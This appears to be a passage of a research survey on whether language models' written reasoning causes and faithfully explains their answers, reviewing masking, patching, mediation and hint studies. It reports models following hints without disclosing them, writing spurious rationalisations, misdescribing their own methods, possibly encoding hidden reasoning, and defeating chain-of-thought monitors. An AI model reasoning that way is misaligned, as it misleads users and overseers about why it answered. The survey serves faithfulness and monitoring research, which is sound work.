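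The same remedy works for the two gunmen, one of whom shot the victim while the other stood ready. If we hold fixed that the second gunman did not fire, the death depends on the first gunman's shot, so that shot was the actual cause.

In a language model, the written reasoning could correspond to G₁ and the direct route from question to answer to G₂. The comparison is imperfect because the second gunman never fired, so keeping him from firing doesn't change what happened. A model might compute an answer directly from the question while also deriving one from its reasoning, as if both gunmen had fired. Blocking the direct route would then change what was happening. The result would show what the reasoning can do alone, which may differ from what it did in the original run.

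### Blocking the direct route

In the example of four boxes of 12 pens from which someone removes 5, the model answers that 43 remain. An experimenter writes replacement reasoning that leads to 42, then tests both the original and the replacement with the direct route from question to answer open and with it blocked.

| Route from question to answer | Reasoning | What the answer would show |
|---|---|---|
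| Open | Original | 43 is the answer to be explained. |
| Open | Leads to 42 | 42: the reasoning controls the answer even though the model could use the question. 43: the reasoning is idle, or the model made up for the change. |
| Blocked | Original | 43: the reasoning is enough without the direct route. Another answer: the reasoning is not enough, or the block has disrupted the model. |
| Blocked | Leads to 42 | 42: the reasoning controls the answer once the backup is gone. 43: the block leaks, or the model has corrected the reasoning. |

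If the model answered 43 in the first three cases and 42 in the last, the direct route would be a backup for the reasoning. If it failed to reach the correct answer whenever the direct route was blocked, regardless of what the reasoning contained, idle reasoning would be a much better explanation.

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses an attention mask to block the direct route from question to answer. The model writes its reasoning normally. When it produces the answer, the mask sets the attention weight on every question token to zero in every layer, so the answer tokens can attend to the reasoning but not the question. Deleting the question would also block this route, but it would change the activations at the reasoning tokens, which the model computed while attending to the question. In the paper's comparison, masking gave better accuracy than deletion and made answers depend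 more on the reasoning.

Even with the mask, the activations at the reasoning tokens still carry some information about the question. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes a similar leak in models that answer questions about images. Stopping the answer token from reading the question directly lowered accuracy only from 58.8% to 53.2%, because tokens between the question and the answer passed the content on. In the pens example, a model could work out 43 at the positions of the replacement reasoning, much as some models compute at filler tokens, and give that answer despite the mask. An answer of 43 would therefore leave it unclear whether the reasoning controlled the answer, though 42 would be good evidence that it did.

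Wang and colleagues use the mask, along with training, to make models depend on their reasoning. The training examples include reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, questions with misleading cues, and reasoning with no question. Across three models and four sets of questions, their measures of dependence on the reasoning improved by an average of 37% over the best alternative method, with competitive accuracy. Models can therefore learn to answer well without reading the question directly. But the training may change how a model uses its reasoning, so we can learn little from these results about models without this training.

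Another way to disable the backup is to choose questions that the model cannot answer directly, like Xin's problems with four or more swaps. This does not require changing the model, but we cannot use it to study the easy questions on which idle reasoning is most plausible.

### Two copies of the same number

A backup can also be another line of the reasoning. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found a clear case when GPT-OSS-20B added three-digit numbers. They prepared 256 pieces of reasoning in a fixed format based on the model's usual style. For 111 + 435, the working included

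111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

and the text then stated the sum twice more before the model gave its answer. When Kang and colleagues changed only the last of these statements, the model always gave the original sum. When they changed the last two, it gave the altered sum 99.2% of the time.

Similarly, changing the first copy of 511 produced a matching change in the next result 9.4% of the time, changing the second did so 21.1% of the time, and changing both did so every time. An experimenter who changed only one copy at a time would have found little effect, even though the two copies together completely controlled the next step.

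The model had access to the original numbers in the question throughout, and Kang and colleagues chose this task partly because the model might be able to do it without written steps. Its answers followed the altered text almost every time. So even if the model could have bypassed the written reasoning, that did not make the reasoning idle.

This result mainly concerns the statements of the sum, which the model only had to copy. The model depended less on the working. When the researchers changed the total at the end of the working, the model repeated the altered figure in the next line only about half the time. They took this as evidence that the model had already determined the answer independently of the reasoning. But the text still contained 541 + 5, so the model could have calculated 546 again from that.

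### Total, direct and indirect effects

So far the reasoning has been the cause under study. In mediation analysis, the question is the cause, and the reasoning is a mediator, meaning a variable that carries some of its influence to the answer. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave definitions that separate this influence from the rest. Suppose an experimenter replaces question q with question q′. Let R(q) be the reasoning the model writes for q, and let Y(q, r) be 1 if the model gives some chosen answer after question q and reasoning r, and 0 if it does not. The effects of the replacement are then

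total effect = E[Y(q′, R(q′))] − E[Y(q, R(q))]

direct effect = E[Y(q′, R(q))] − E[Y(q, R(q))]

indirect effect = E[Y(q, R(q′))] − E[Y(q, R(q))]

where E is an average over runs. The direct effect comes from changing the question while keeping the old reasoning. The indirect effect comes from keeping the old question while inserting the reasoning that the model would write for the new one.

These quantities are hard to measure in medicine because researchers can rarely observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. With a language model, an experimenter can put any reasoning after any question.

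A small total effect can hide a large indirect one because the two routes can cancel. Suppose a model chooses option B 40% of the time, and an experimenter then adds a hint favouring B to the question. If the old reasoning is kept, the hint raises the rate to 70%. But the hint also leads the model to write new reasoning against B, and pairing that reasoning with the original question lowers the rate to 10%. With both the hint and the new reasoning, the rate is 40% again. The total effect is zero, the direct effect is +30 points and the indirect effect is −30 points.

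In this example the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, as they always do in linear systems. With a backup they do not. Suppose a model keeps its original answer as long as either the question or the reasoning supports it. Changing only the question has no effect, because the reasoning still supports the answer. Changing only the reasoning has no effect either, because the question still supports it. Both the direct and the indirect effect are zero, yet changing the two together changes the answer every time. Pearl's general formula allows for this:

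total effect (q to q′) = indirect effect (q to q′) − direct effect (q′ to q).

The example also suggests a way to disable the backup. After the experimenter replaces the question with one that does not support the original answer, swapping between the two pieces of reasoning will switch the answer. This follows the geneticist's procedure, with the new question keeping the backup inactive. It needs no attention mask, but a mismatch between question and reasoning could disturb the model.

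In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) applied mediation analysis to written reasoning. They had GPT-4 alter questions, for instance by changing "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to ask about Neptune, and removed poor alterations by hand. They measured the indirect effect as the fall in accuracy when the original question came with the altered question's reasoning, and the direct effect as the fall when the altered question came with the original reasoning. The table gives both in percentage points.

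| Task | ChatGPT: indirect | ChatGPT: direct | GPT-4: indirect | GPT-4: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about general knowledge | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| School maths | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

On school maths, GPT-4's indirect effect was less than half of ChatGPT's. Paul and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often judged the substituted steps to be wrong and then wrote correct ones. These corrections lowered its score, so we can't tell from the 21 points how much GPT-4 relied on its own steps when nobody had changed them.

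Paul and colleagues also found smaller indirect effects on longer maths problems. For Llama 3 70B, the effect fell from 66.9 points on two-step problems to 37.5 on six-step problems. They took this to mean that longer reasoning was less faithful. But accuracy can't drop by more than its starting value, so the effect would also shrink if the model solved fewer of the long problems to begin with.

### Patching a stated step

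In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared editing the reasoning text with changing the underlying activations. They gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B chains of facts in the form "The r of X is Y". The names were invented, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. To answer, a model had to follow two to six links and write down the name it reached at each one.

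For each link, the researchers made a second version of the prompt in which one altered fact led to a different name. The original prompt contained the facts needed to continue from that name, so the altered step implied a specific wrong answer. They then intervened in two ways:

- In the patching test, they saved the activations at the tokens where the model wrote the different name in the second version. They inserted these at one layer of the original run, at the tokens where the model stated the corresponding step, and let it continue. The text of that step did not change.
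- In the editing test, they replaced the name in the written text, removed everything after it and let the model continue.

Patching activations at layer 8 led Qwen3-4B to the predicted wrong answer in 76.9% of cases, and editing the text did so in 88.2%. Inserting the same activations at random positions produced that answer in about 11% of cases, and inserting them after the model had answered never did. Because the wrong answers matched the prediction, these results are strong evidence that the specific content of the stated steps influenced the model's answer.

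Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how much the reasoning causes the answer. In matched cases, 111 steps led to the predicted answer only with text editing, and 14 only with activation patching. The gap between the methods was 20.2 percentage points for two-link chains and 6.6 for six-link chains. They warn that editing may therefore be most misleading on easy problems, where fluent reasoning inspires the most confidence.

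But editing the text is also an intervention, and a more direct test of whether the text controls the answer. Patching one layer leaves the original name in the text and its original activations in the layers below. Later tokens can still attend to those activations, so the original name can still influence the answer. Even patching the relevant fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer in only 83% of cases, fewer than editing the written step. Some of the gap between editing and patching is therefore probably because patching is a weaker manipulation.

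Similarly, Qwen3-4B's rate under patching stayed between 75% and 79% at every length, and the gap was wider on short chains because editing worked better there. That is unsurprising, since the model had fewer links to follow after the edit and so fewer chances to make a mistake.

Patching produced the predicted answer less often in the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. The rate was 54.8% overall and fell from 68% at two links to 30% at six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane suggest that the model's reasoning became mere narration as the problems got harder. But editing the text produced the predicted answer only 9 to 19 points more often than patching across this range, and less than half the time at six links. The model may often have made mistakes after the altered step, like the models that could not track swaps in Xin's experiment.

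The study used only runs with a correct answer in exactly the required format. That left 224 of 250 problems for the larger model but only 120 for the smaller one, so the two models' results come from different sets of problems. The researchers also did not report how often the models could answer without writing out steps. The results show that the written steps mattered, but not whether the models could have bypassed them.

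### Evidence of bypassing in other small models

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, reached a very different result for the same Qwen3-4B. They presented questions with and without reasoning, then replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from the run without reasoning. As a control, they made the same kind of replacement at random positions outside the reasoning. With d for the fall in the log probability of a given answer, their score for each layer was

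score = (d at reasoning tokens − d at random tokens) / (d at reasoning tokens + d at random tokens).

They set the score to zero if it was negative or if both falls were tiny. A score of 1 would mean only the reasoning tokens mattered. On yes-or-no questions, the average score across layers was 0.123 for the highest-scoring model, 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and zero for Qwen3-4B. A small Phi-4 model trained for reasoning scored 0.082, while the ordinary Phi-4, nearly four times as large, scored 0.007.

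The difference in tasks may explain part of the contrast. A model can often recall the answer to a general-knowledge question, but not to a question about a chain of invented names. But the models in this study were also reading supplied text instead of reasoning they had written. The researchers used only 20 yes-or-no questions, and each prompt included facts and evidence from the dataset. They also used ten questions from a set about common misconceptions, where the only "reasoning" was the sentence "Let's think step by step." That sentence contains nothing about the answer, so scores near zero on that set are unsurprising.

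Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score low without having bypassed its reasoning. It may read the reasoning in early layers and copy what it needs to other positions. Replacing the activations at the reasoning tokens in later layers then has no effect. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane observed something similar in Qwen3-4B, where patching stopped working by layer 20 of 36. Such copying cannot fully explain a score of zero in every layer, but a replacement confined to one layer can still miss content that the model reads in other layers.

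DialoGPT-large, a conversational model, had scores ranging from zero on five of 20 school maths problems to 0.87 on one. Scores tended to be higher on problems that needed more calculation. This variation makes it unlikely that the method finds bypassing in every case, though the solutions again came from the dataset.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for concepts shared between direct and reasoned answers in five models of about 2 to 9 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. They used sparse autoencoders to identify features that were active at the answer position both when a model answered directly and when it reasoned first. They then removed these features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell.

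Removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially, but removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect. The results were similar when Wang and colleagues removed the shared features from the run with reasoning. They interpret a larger drop in probability as evidence of more faithful reasoning. The drop was usually largest in the middle to late layers. Some features that mattered to the answer did not correspond to anything in the written text.

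These results show that both answers depend on many of the same internal features, but not that the written reasoning activated those features. If the question activated them in both runs and the reasoning had no effect, removing them would still lower the probability of both answers. The study included only questions on which the direct and reasoned answers agreed. This avoids confusing the effect with gains in accuracy, but it limits the test to questions the model could answer the same way without the reasoning. To distinguish a backup from idle reasoning, the researchers would also have to change the reasoning and see whether the shared features changed with it.

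### When a test changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues object that an intervention can change the mechanism it is meant to measure. A model might normally use a number in its working but stop relying on it once an experimenter has altered it. The experiment would then make the number look less important than it had been.

They tested this on the step 511 + 30 = 541. Changing the second 511 in the text had produced a matching change in the result 21.1% of the time. They then repeated the edit while fixing the model's attention pattern, which determines how much each position reads from every other position. The result followed the edit 73.3% of the time with patterns taken from unaltered runs on other sums, but only 14.7% of the time with patterns taken from altered runs. Fixing the attention was therefore not enough to produce the increase. The model seems to have shifted its attention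 in response to the altered number, which made it less likely to use that number.

Patching activations in the middle layers also made the result follow the change more often than editing the text did. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model uses its early layers to check for errors and adjusts before the later layers use the number. The evidence from other steps is weaker, since most showed smaller effects. When the model had to restate the final sum, it followed the edit less often with its attention fixed to patterns from unaltered runs than with the text edit alone. Imposing attention from another problem may itself disrupt the model.

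The objection matters most for claims about what actually caused the model's original answer. The experiment still correctly shows how the model answers when it reads the altered text, including the effect of the shift in attention, but the altered run may be poor evidence of which route produced the answer in the original run.

Compared with patching, editing the text overstated the importance of the reasoning in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's look-up chains and understated it in Kang and colleagues' sums. One possible reason is that the model is less likely to detect a wrong name than a false sum. A wrong name in a look-up chain contradicts only one fact among many in the prompt, while a false sum contradicts both arithmetic the model knows and an unedited copy of the number in the working.

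## Whether reasoning that controls the answer also explains it

If an experiment shows that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, then the reasoning is a cause of the answer. But it may not explain why the model gave that answer, which is what readers usually want to know. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Reasoning can control an answer without being faithful, and the reverse is also possible.

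### Hints that go unmentioned

The usual test is to add a hint to the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered multiple-choice options so that the right one was always in the same position. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong. Such biases lowered accuracy by up to 36%, but the models never mentioned the ordering in their reasoning.

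The bias can also change the reasoning. A commenter on nostalgebraist's *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) gives an example from the same study. The user suggested that the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was not sensible, though it is. The model then wrote that shooting from outside the eighteen was not a common phrase in soccer, without mentioning the user's suggestion.

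Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested newer models by adding an explicit answer to the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. However, Young later measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 with different questions and hints.

These studies alone don't show whether the reasoning controlled the answer. The hint might have changed the reasoning, which then led the model to the hinted option, or the model might have taken the option straight from the hint and written a rationalisation. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4" and wrote a spurious derivation ending in 4. An analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the hint determined the answer and the written steps had little effect.

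Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used mediation analysis to separate a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. They gave three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. In at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer, the model did not mention the hint. They then took reasoning that a model had written in response to the professor hint, but that did not mention the hint, and placed it after the original question. This raised the probability of the hinted option for all three models on all three sets of questions. For some combinations of model and question set, it had a larger effect than adding the hint and keeping the reasoning written without it.

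So the hint influenced the answer partly through the reasoning, even though a reader would not have learned of the hint from that reasoning. However, the language model that checked for mentions of the hint found only 31% of those that people found. Some reasoning classified as not mentioning the hint may therefore have mentioned it.

Zaman and Srivastava regard such reasoning as incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't include every influence on a model. To support this view, they collected many attempts at each question and found that a Gemma model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint in at least one of 16 attempts. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts, independently each time, would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and someone who read only one of its attempts would usually see no mention of the hint.

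Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that even when a model needs its reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning can fail to show a monitor (a person or program that checks it) what influenced the answer.

Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that, on realistic prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 16.3% of question pairs unfaithfully, ChatGPT-4o 7.0% and DeepSeek-R1 5.3%.

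### True accounts of answers already reached

Many experiments count reasoning as faithful only if the question influences the answer solely through the reasoning. Nostalgebraist argues that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for the reasoning to explain the answer accurately.

Reasoning can explain an answer without controlling it. A model may work out the answer to an easy question while reading it, then draw on that work for both the written reasoning and the answer. Similarly, a person might see at once that 15 × 4 = 60, because two fifteens make 30 and two thirties make 60. If they write this down afterwards, they accurately describe how they got the result, even though writing it down did not help them get it.

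The pattern is not sufficient either, because the text may contain the kind of code that rewording tests look for. A model might write that the answer is A because of B, while encoding in the same text that it is A because of C. If the model relied only on the code, the visible argument would be a false account of how it reached its answer.

Nostalgebraist also doubts that planted mistakes reveal much about accuracy. In an imagined case, an experimenter takes control of someone's voice, makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then lets them finish a sentence about the main language of Paris. A person who says "French" counts as unfaithful because they contradict the planted words, but this does not show that their own explanations are false. When a commenter gave this story to a range of language models, nearly all answered "French", while Claude 3 Opus repeatedly answered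 "Italian".

Idle reasoning, which doesn't change the answer, can be true, but Lanham and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect it to be faithful. A mistake in such reasoning would not make the answer wrong, so rewarding correct answers would do little to discourage such mistakes. Barez and colleagues cite the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which solved 36 + 59 partly with a stored pattern for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When researchers asked how it had found the answer, it falsely described the school method of carrying the one. The model gave this account after it had answered, so the account could not have affected the answer.

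### The case for causal checks

Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat written reasoning as an explanation without causal evidence. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret models. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so. A doctor might trust a diagnosis because the reasoning follows clinical guidelines, even though the model relied on an irrelevant feature of the scan.

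They require faithful reasoning to be sound, causally relevant to the answer, and complete enough to disclose the relevant causes. To test relevance, they suggest replacing a statement with its opposite and counting it as irrelevant if the answer stays the same. This test is too strict when the reasoning contains a backup, such as the repeated sums in Kang and colleagues' experiment.

By this standard, idle reasoning can't be faithful, even if it describes the model's process accurately, because it isn't causally relevant. Nostalgebraist asks only whether the text reflects the actual process, so part of the disagreement is about the word "faithful". The rest is about how much to trust reasoning that nobody has tested. Nostalgebraist recommends reading it in good faith and points out that other ways of interpreting models have similar flaws. For example, if a researcher changes one internal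 feature, a later part of the model may compensate. These flaws are a reason to test the other methods too, but they don't show that untested reasoning is reliable enough for a medical diagnosis.

### Three requirements and one triangle

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, divide faithfulness into three requirements. With P for the prompt, C for the reasoning and A for the answer, they are:

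- Sufficiency: the reasoning determines the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: the prompt adds almost nothing to what the reasoning reveals about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Here H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer given the reasoning, and I(P; A | C) is how much also knowing the prompt would reduce that uncertainty.

Barez and colleagues use the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Its third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. Suppose half the prompts include the false hint 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model always answers 30 without the hint. The table shows three ways it might respond to the hint.

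| | The hint acts through the reasoning | The hint bypasses the reasoning | The model ignores the hint, and its reasoning is idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter in the reasoning | 32 | 30 | 30 |
| Answer | 32 | 32 | 30 |
| Sufficient? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Complete? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Necessary? | Yes | No | No |
| True account of how the model got the answer? | No | No | Possibly |

If the model copies 32 into its reasoning and takes the answer from there, the reasoning meets all three requirements, but a reader never learns about the hint. This is because the completeness formula tests whether the prompt affects the answer without going through the reasoning, not whether the reasoning mentions every influence.

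If the hint bypasses the reasoning, the same reasoning comes before the answer 30 in half of the cases and 32 in the other half, so a reader can tell which answer will follow only from the prompt. If the model works out 30 while reading the question, it doesn't need the written reasoning to reach the answer, although that reasoning may describe the calculation exactly.

Jia and colleagues call the three requirements logically independent. Reasoning can determine an answer that the model reaches without it, for example, and a model can need reasoning that omits something important from the prompt. But sufficiency and completeness are not fully independent, because

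I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) ≤ H(A | C).

Reasoning that leaves no uncertainty about the answer is therefore always complete in this sense. In practice, Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by the uncertainty of a separate model that reads the reasoning, and that model can assign high probability to a wrong answer. If the reasoning ends in 30 and the answer is 32, the separate model may assign high probability to 30, and the reasoning will wrongly count as sufficient.

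They tested their measures on two models, using questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to language-model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 54.3% of the time. The measure of uncertainty ranked the models in the same order, as did measures of how sensitive the answer was to small changes at each token. A measure of necessity based on blocking attention to the reasoning reversed the order. With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have a 50% chance of ranking them in the same order as the judges.

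One of their training experiments more clearly separates whether a hint influences the answer from whether the model discloses it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. As ordinary training went on, the model became less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed. When they let only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the training updates, the model kept explicitly acknowledging hints at a stable rate. Both versions followed wrong hints at similar rates.

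### Explanations as answers to what-if questions

Woodward holds that a causal explanation must show how the outcome would have been different if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain the outcome, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Idle reasoning likewise doesn't cause the answer, because the model would have given the same answer without it.

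Idle reasoning may still describe the real cause of the answer. An experimenter can test this by changing the question instead of the reasoning. In the triangle example, the reasoning implies that legs of 9 cm and 12 cm would give a perimeter of 36 cm. If the model answers 36 for that triangle, and its answers for other triangles also match, the reasoning correctly describes how the answer depends on the sides.

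Passing such a test does not prove that the model used the method it described. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one. That method gives the right result for any sum, so the explanation would correctly predict the model's other answers whenever it added correctly, even if it used a different method. To tell which method it used, researchers would have to look at its errors or its activations.

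A single counterfactual is also a poor explanation. White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, imagine a bank's program that rejects a loan applicant who earns $32,000 but would have accepted one who earned $35,000. This leaves open whether $34,000 and a business degree would have been enough. They argue that an explanation also needs a general relation between the inputs and the decision, even if it holds only for similar cases. Similarly, if a model mentions a professor's hint, we still don't know whether it would have followed a student's hint, or ignored the professor's on an easier question.

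### Predicting answers from idle reasoning

Accuracy usually means how often a model's answers are right. It can also mean how often someone who reads the reasoning correctly predicts the model's answer, and idle reasoning can score very well on this measure. In the earlier example of two models with identical transcripts, one of which ignored what it wrote, a reader could predict every answer from either model by looking at the last line of its reasoning.

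For some purposes, prediction may be enough. Experiments by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), suggest that reasoning might contain enough information to monitor models in practice, even if it leaves out some influences.

Predicting how a model will answer a different question is a harder test, and closer to Woodward's standard. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models yes-or-no tasks, such as judging from a short description whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features. They did this once with the model's explanation of its first answer and once without it. The researchers calculated

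gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises a reader's accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from another model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own behaviour that outsiders lack. Gains rose with size among the Qwen3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary models.

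The models gave their answers and explanations in random order. An explanation that follows an answer cannot have caused it, so some of the explanations were causally idle. The reported gains combine both orders, so they do not show how much the idle explanations helped.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

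*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less favourable result for open-ended prompts on which models had behaved unusually or made mistakes. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five other models predict what the Qwen models would do on altered prompts. After training to improve them, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because they included confident, specific claims about other cases that were often wrong. Explanations may have been more useful in Mayne and colleagues' study because its patient descriptions contained only a few features that could affect a yes-or-no answer.
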